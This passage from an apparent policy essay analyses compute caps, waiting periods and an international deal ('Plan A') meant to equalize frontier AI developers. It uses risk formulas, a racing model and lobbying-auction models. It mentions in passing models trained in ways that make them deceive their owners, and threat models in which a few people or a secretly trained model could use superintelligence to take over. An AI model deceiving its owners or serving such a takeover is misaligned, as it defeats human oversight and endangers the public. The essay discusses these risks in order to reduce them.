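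Exemptions could let a follower use a better model than the leader can. Anthropic's rule covers new frontier models, and Amodei's longer wait would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, according to Diario TI. A follower's new model might be neither. If the nine-month rule had a similar exemption, a follower seven months behind could immediately use a model as good as the leader's seven-month-old one, while the leader could use only models at least nine months old.

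Anthropic's 14-day rule is also voluntary, so rivals that don't adopt it could gain up to a week of progress on Anthropic with each new model. Among American labs that are only a few months apart, this might start to matter after several models.

### A compute ceiling that rises every year

A 2023 post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that the limit on training runs should grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a hundredfold every decade. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, roughly threefold. For year y, the limit in FLOP is

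K(y) = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022))

This gives 10^24 FLOP for 2022, 6.3 × 10^24 for 2026 and 10^26 for 2032. The post starts the schedule at a past date so that countries gain nothing by delaying negotiations. It models the target on the 2°C goal for global warming, which many governments and organisations could support even while disagreeing about policy.

GPT-4 was over the limit when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By the post's estimate of its training compute, the schedule would not have allowed it until March 2029. A commenter objected that the plan was much less likely to win support because companies without a model of that size would have to accept second-class status for six years. If OpenAI could keep GPT-4, the schedule would protect its lead until the limit rose to GPT-4's level.

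Now suppose the ceiling starts at the leader's 10^26 FLOP. The leader can increase its runs by 58% a year, so the follower is chasing a moving limit. If the follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it needs is

t = ln(10) / (ln(g) − ln(1.58))

Under a rising ceiling, a follower that triples its compute each year catches up in about 3.6 years, compared with 2.1 under a fixed cap. One that doubles its compute each year takes almost ten years, compared with 3.3. A follower growing by less than 58% a year falls further behind the rising ceiling.

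Training at the rising limit would also cost companies more. After 3.6 years the limit reaches about 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a single run of that size would cost $1.1 billion at the rental price used earlier, compared with $205 million for a run at the fixed cap. Some companies that could have afforded the smaller run would surely drop out.

The post suggests adjusting the limit for algorithmic progress. If a major innovation reduced the compute needed for a given result by some factor, regulators would multiply the measured compute of any run that used it by that factor. If they counted all progress this way and methods improved threefold a year, the actual FLOP permitted would fall by two-thirds each year. The follower would then need about 1.6 years to close the whole 17-fold gap, including the part due to methods. A commenter suggested adjusting the limit with a basket of benchmarks instead,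 much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods.

The main argument for letting the ceiling rise is that a fixed one leaves more capacity unused. If the leader's stock of chips grew fourfold a year and the law lapsed after three years, the leader could jump to a run 64 times larger than a fixed cap had allowed. Under the rising ceiling, the jump would be about 16-fold. Followers would fall behind suddenly in either case, but by less under the rising one.

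### Which gaps each rule would close

The table uses the same assumptions as before and applies each rule to the leader and to the follower, which has a tenth of the leader's compute. "Widens" means the leader could move chips from larger training runs to that activity, or the rule would cut the follower's research more than the leader's.

| Rule | Size of the largest run | Training methods | Post-training and reasoning | Compute for research |
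|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute cap on each run | Removes the gap after 2.1 years | Keeps it | Keeps or widens it | Keeps or widens it |
| Perplexity ceiling | Removes its effect on the base model after 1.3 years | Removes its effect on the base model, keeps the difference in cost | Keeps or widens it | Keeps or widens it |
| 15% research share for everyone | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it, or widens it if the follower used a larger share before |
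| 15% research share for the leader only | Narrows it | Probably narrows it slowly | Narrows it | Narrows it from 10 to 1 to 2.3 to 1 |
| Waiting period | Keeps it | Mostly keeps it, but can remove the leader's head start with new models | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Compute ceiling rising 58% a year | Removes it after 3.6 years | Keeps it, unless regulators adjust for better methods | Keeps or widens it | Keeps or widens it |

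## Judge what many near-equal developers mean for risk and for agreement

A rule that closes these gaps leaves more developers with systems at the highest permitted level. More organisations could cause a catastrophe, but none of them could easily dominate the rest. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on how dangerous a system at the cap is and how carefully developers behave when their rivals are close.

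### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their failures are independent. The probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer's yearly risk, p, is 2%, the combined yearly risk is 5.9% with three developers and 33% with twenty. But a cap could also make each developer safer by keeping its systems weaker. If it cuts p to 0.25%, the combined risk with twenty developers is 4.9%, slightly below the original 5.9%. To offset the increase from three developers to twenty, the cap has to cut p to 0.30%, which is nearly a sevenfold reduction.

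All these probabilities are invented, but the formula shows how much the argument depends on p. Under a fixed cap, p could still rise as algorithms improve. If p started at 0.25% and doubled every year, the risk from twenty developers would be back at 33% after three years.

The developers also won't be equally careful. If nineteen each have a yearly risk of 0.25% and one has a risk of 5%, the combined yearly risk is 9.4%, and more than half of it comes from the careless one. A regulator with few inspectors might therefore lower the risk more by looking for the worst developer than by reducing the number of developers.

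### Shared methods and shared flaws

The formula assumes that developers fail independently, but those that copy each other's methods probably don't. If twenty companies use the same training technique and it produces models that deceive their owners, all twenty have the problem.

A slightly better formula separates a shared risk q, which affects everyone at once, from a risk r that each developer faces alone:

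P = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − r)^n

If q and r are both 1%, each developer still has a yearly risk of about 2%. The chance of at least one failure among twenty developers is 19%, down from 33% when their risks are fully independent. If the whole 2% were shared, that chance would be 2%, however many developers there were.

But a shared failure is likely to be worse, because no unaffected developer would be left whose systems could help contain the damage. The chance that all twenty developers fail in the same year is 1% if they share a 1% risk, but practically zero if each has an independent risk of 2%.

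Equalization would probably raise the part of the risk that developers share, because followers catch up partly by copying. Plan A would encourage copying by making research public. Its regulators could also cause many companies to fail together if they approved a dangerous method that those companies then adopted. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo calls mistaken approval by regulators his team's number one concern.

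Publication could also lower q, since outsiders might find a common flaw before it causes harm. An early accident at one company could also warn the other nineteen. The formula leaves out both effects, and it is hard to say what the net effect would be.

### More teams in a race

The value of p may depend on the number of developers, because a company with a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

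A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can easily win by dropping its precautions.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety depends on the gap Δ between the top two:

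s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety to overtake the leader. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. A cap that brings developers close together could therefore make the eventual winner more reckless.

The number of teams also matters. The table applies the paper's formulas to e = 0.5 and μ = 4, values chosen for illustration.

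| What each team knows | Disaster risk with 2 teams | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 4.7% | 4.0% | 64% |
| Every team's capability | 12% | 27% | 64% |

If capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the top two tend to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ / (n + 1), which falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.19 with twenty.

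If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. A weak team is less likely to win with five teams than with two, so the risk falls slightly. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, which holds only when capability matters a lot. With these values, the exception disappears well before there are twenty teams, because competition becomes so intense that even strong teams cut back on safety.

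In this model, a compute cap that narrowed the range of capabilities would lower μ. If μ fell from 4 to 1, the risk with five teams and public capabilities would rise from 27% to 67%. Halving hostility, e, to 0.25 while leaving μ at 4 would instead cut the risk from 27% to 14%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects.

The model fits a capped industry only loosely, because its teams race to a finish line that an effective cap stops them from reaching. Companies at the cap would still compete for customers and better methods, but the prize would be smaller. The model is more relevant to a secret project that breaks the cap, or to the race that follows when the cap ends.

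The model also counts only disasters caused by the winner, whereas the earlier formula counts a failure by any developer. In an industry with twenty widely used systems, the fifteenth-place developer can still cause a catastrophe. Teams in the model can also choose any level of safety. If inspectors could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster in the model would never exceed 10%, however many teams took part.

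### A spending cap that evens the odds

A cap can also draw weaker competitors into a contest they would otherwise give up. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale studied two lobbyists who compete for a prize such as a government contract. The politician gives it to whoever spends more, and both lose what they spend, an arrangement economists call an all-pay auction. AI training is similar in that a company that comes second doesn't recover what it spent on compute.

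If the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger lobbyist and v₂ to the weaker one, then without a cap

weaker side's chance of winning = v₂ / (2 × v₁)

expected total spending = v₂ × (v₁ + v₂) / (2 × v₁)

With values of 100 and 50, the weaker side wins 25% of the time. On average, the stronger side spends 25 and the weaker side 12.5, for a total of 37.5. The weaker side spends nothing half the time because its rival can so easily outspend it, and this lets the stronger side spend less too.

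A cap of 24 stops the stronger side from scaring off its rival. Both now spend 24, and each wins half the time. The stronger side spends slightly less than before, but the weaker side spends almost twice as much, so the total rises to 48.

| Cap on each side's spending | Weaker side's chance of winning | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 37.5 |
| 30 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 24 | 50% | 48 |
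| 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 50% | 20 |

With these values, a cap raises total spending only if it is between 18.75 and 25. A lower cap still equalizes the odds but reduces total spending.

More bidders can widen that range. Suppose four lobbyists value the prize at 100, 50, 48 and 40. Without a cap, only the top two spend anything, and their total is 37.5. Under a cap of 15, the top three each spend 15, which raises the total to 45. If only the top two were competing, the cap would lower the total to 30.

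There is some evidence of such entry in real politics. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* finds that American states that limited contributions by political action committees ended up with more of these committees, although very strict limits reduced the number. The paper explains the increase by a different mechanism, in which a moderate cap strengthens a lobby's bargaining position with the politician.

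Che and Gale suggest that limiting what each competitor spends on research and development could raise total spending and bring the innovation about sooner. That would work against a government that had imposed a cap to slow AI down.

Other work on lobbying gives reasons for doubt. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the spending expected before anyone knows how much the competitors value the prize. A government setting a cap on AI would be similarly uninformed.

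A compute cap may also be easy to get around. Pastine and Pastine describe two models from 2006 in which lobbyists can exceed a lobbying cap by more expensive routes. If the politician has no preference between policies, the cap in these models changes neither the outcome nor what the lobbyists spend. A limit on the size of a training run leaves developers similar routes, including post-training, synthetic data and more runs.

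The effect on discouraged competitors seems likely to carry over to AI, since a follower that would never try to match a leader's next run may try to match a run at a fixed limit. The equal odds carry over less well. Chance decides the winner between two lobbyists who spend the same amount, whereas the developer with better methods will usually build the better model even if a rival also trains at the cap. The leader may therefore still be able to deter its rivals.

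Che and Gale hold the value of the prize constant, but a cap on training may lower it because the cap makes the product weaker. If the cap of 24 also reduced the values from 100 and 50 to 60 and 30, the cap would no longer even the odds or raise total spending. The weaker side's chance of winning would stay at 25%, and total spending would average 22.5, below the original 37.5.

Higher total spending doesn't necessarily mean higher risk, because developers could spend the extra money on safety research or on many harmless models. For AI, the lobbying model is better at predicting how many companies will take part than how dangerous their systems will be.

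### When the cap ends

Equality under the cap could disappear within months of the cap's repeal. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and three developers have each trained a model at that limit. The leader has 1.28 million H100s, a follower has 128,000, and a newcomer has bought only the 32,000 it needs to reach the cap in a 90-day run. Ninety days after the cap ends, the leader could finish a run 40 times larger and the follower one 4 times larger, while the newcomer would still be at 10^26 FLOP.

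If the cap ended, the companies that had spent the least to match the leader would fall furthest behind. Any company that expected the cap to end would have a reason to buy chips it couldn't yet use for a large training run, and the richest companies could buy the most. They might also have tested new methods in small experiments and be waiting to try them at scale.

The restart would probably be a race. Many developers would begin from nearly the same point, with a good idea of one another's abilities, and the first large training run could decide who led. The Armstrong model gives its highest risks under conditions close to these. However, differences in chip stocks would soon widen the gaps between developers again.

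Plan A has this problem on a larger scale because it lets the world's stock of compute keep growing. Forethought cites the plan's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, with 100 times as much compute as in 2030, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be 25 times faster and take about two weeks. By 2040 it would be roughly 600 times faster and take about 15 hours.

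Kokotajlo acknowledges the danger. His team proposes ensuring that the United States and China can destroy each other's new data centres if the deal fails. Chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, for instance the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could disable them with less risk of a world war. If this worked, both sides would return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

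Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, argues that a country may hesitate to destroy its rival's chips when it would lose its own in return, especially once its economy depends on them. Kokotajlo replies that a government would accept the loss if it feared something worse. If it didn't act, it presumably judged the danger to be modest, though he admits the government could be wrong.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that such exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Countries can hide or protect enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack, but a data centre in a third country has no such protection. Its owner might therefore rush to use it before losing it.

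Davidson would rather stop the growth of compute and let software improve. If that deal failed, companies would need time to build more chips before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. Extra chips could also run safer methods that need, say, ten times as much compute.

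Davidson's version has an advantage for equality between developers that neither of them dwells on. If nobody can build up a large stock of chips, a tie at the cap is less likely to vanish on the day the cap ends. An ordinary limit on training runs has neither safeguard, since companies can keep buying chips and nobody has a plan to remove them.

A sudden end is quite likely. Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year. The deal would then have about a 19% chance of failing during the 3.3 years the 100× follower needs to reach the cap.

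Some arms control agreements have lasted much longer than others. Astral Codex Ten mentions the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades. Russia's war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### The case for many developers

Plan A calls for many developers to reach the frontier because of what a single winner could do. AI Futures Project expects that, on the current path, a tiny group of people, or even one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options this gave them would amount to taking over the world. This danger would exist even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

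Rivals with comparable systems could resist an attempt to take over the world, but the pace of progress matters as well as the number of rivals. Kokotajlo argues that during an intelligence explosion, a company six months behind might face an overwhelming difference in capability. At an ordinary pace, a six-month lead would not be enough for a takeover. A cap that slows progress can therefore make a small gap less dangerous even if the gap remains.

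He also thinks catch-up would reduce the risk of war. A country that expects a rival to gain unbeatable AI has a reason to attack before that happens, but less reason if it expects to reach the frontier itself.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, he worries that even with many developers, "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could act together as an oligarchy. This is why Plan A also requires companies to publish how they train their models, a rule he compares to ingredient labels on food. If a company secretly trained its AI to favour a political candidate or obey only its chief executive, outsiders could find out from the training records.

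Unlike a monopoly, a developer with rivals would face useful critics, because the rivals have the expertise to find its mistakes and a commercial reason to look. Kokotajlo compares this to a court with a lawyer on each side, because the regulator hears from both the developer and a competitor that wants to prove the system unsafe.

This benefit depends on publication, which a plain compute cap doesn't require. Twenty companies that kept their methods secret would create just as many extra chances of an accident but receive much less scrutiny. They would still limit one another's power, so a plain cap might reduce the danger of dictatorship while increasing the danger of an accident.

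Plan A would also keep the parameters of advanced models from the public. Companies would share their recipes and sell access to their models, but a terrorist couldn't download one and remove its safeguards. This would keep the number of organisations holding a frontier system in the dozens. Publishing the parameters would make n in the failure formula much larger.

Armstrong and colleagues would merge teams to reduce the pressure to cut corners, whereas Plan A would create more of them to spread power. The disagreement is partly about which disaster to fear more. Fewer developers are better if most of the danger comes from accidents during a race, but more are better if it comes from the people who control a successful system, provided that the developers don't join forces. Kokotajlo also takes accidents very seriously, and gives a chance of about 15% that Plan A would end in total catastrophe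 even if governments adopted it.

### Who gains from signing

Followers have the most to gain from an agreement that lets them catch up. The leader gives up a position it might have kept, so it may refuse. Friedman considers this the plan's basic political problem. China would be drawn to a deal that gave it access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, but Washington is likely to reject a deal with those terms. If the deal instead protected a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

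A small calculation shows when such a deal could work. Suppose that without a deal, the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race and the follower 20%, unless a catastrophe ruins both. Let r be the chance of that catastrophe. A deal carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, as in Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, and otherwise gives the leader a share x of what the winner would have had. Each side cares only about its own share. The leader gains from signing if

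0.85 × x > 0.8 × (1 − r)

and the follower gains if

0.85 × (1 − x) > 0.2 × (1 − r)

An equal split always suits the follower, but it suits the leader only if the chance that racing ends in catastrophe is above 47%. If both sides think that chance is 30%, a deal benefits both only if it gives the leader a share between 66% and 84%. An equal split falls outside that range, even though it would make both countries much safer.

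Lower enmity, meaning that developers mind losing to each other less, reduces risk-taking in the Armstrong model and also makes a deal easier to reach. If each side valued the other's success half as much as its own, the leader would accept an equal split once r was above 29%.

Kokotajlo responds to the complaint about America's lead by saying the country would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. In the scenario, the deal even secures part of the compute lead for the future. He calls the loss of secret methods "a serious concession to China" and is happy for negotiators to ask for something in return. In terms of the calculation, they could raise x until both sides were willing to sign.

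He also argues that "the leader" is many people with different interests. A president or chief executive might hope to control the winning system, but most Americans, including most employees of the AI companies, would have no share in that power. They would have good reason to prefer a tie to a contest that could end in dictatorship or war. This is a fair point about their interests, but the people with the most to lose from the deal also have the most influence over it.

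Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company has a reason to object to Plan A, since it would lose its own advantage, but many American officials probably share its view of China.

Kokotajlo guessed that the United States was less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead is more inclined to think things are going well. China may not want one yet either. He thinks its leaders probably believe time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. They might change their minds if they saw more accidents or concluded they couldn't catch up.

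Friedman doubts that a better understanding of the risks would be enough to secure an agreement. Chinese leaders could understand the risks fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a consortium that inspected their research and limited their military. He would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, joint tests for specific dangers and inspections of a few civilian data centres. These would give away little of anyone's lead and would do little to equalize developers.

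Since the plan was published, Kokotajlo has moved some way toward a gradual approach. He now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and seek a deal if China races ahead. This would let the United States, as the leader, slow down before deciding what to ask for in return.

Even a deal that both sides welcomed at first could become harder to keep as the follower caught up. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay quoted by Bayesian Investor, argues that a rising country can't bind its future self, so a declining one can't trust its promises and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. The essay raises the hope that powerful AI could enforce such promises, but Bayesian Investor expects AI's ability to do so to be weak when Plan A would need it.

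Any later agreement would also need to satisfy more parties. If each developer has a 95% chance of complying with a new safety rule, the chance that all of them comply is 86% for three developers and 36% for twenty. Governments can reduce the problem by negotiating for their companies, so an agreement covering twenty developers in four countries might need only four signatures. But Friedman points out that countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests, and that the chip industry gives them bargaining power. Each could ask for exemptions or access to technology, and every exemption would make the developers at the cap less equal.
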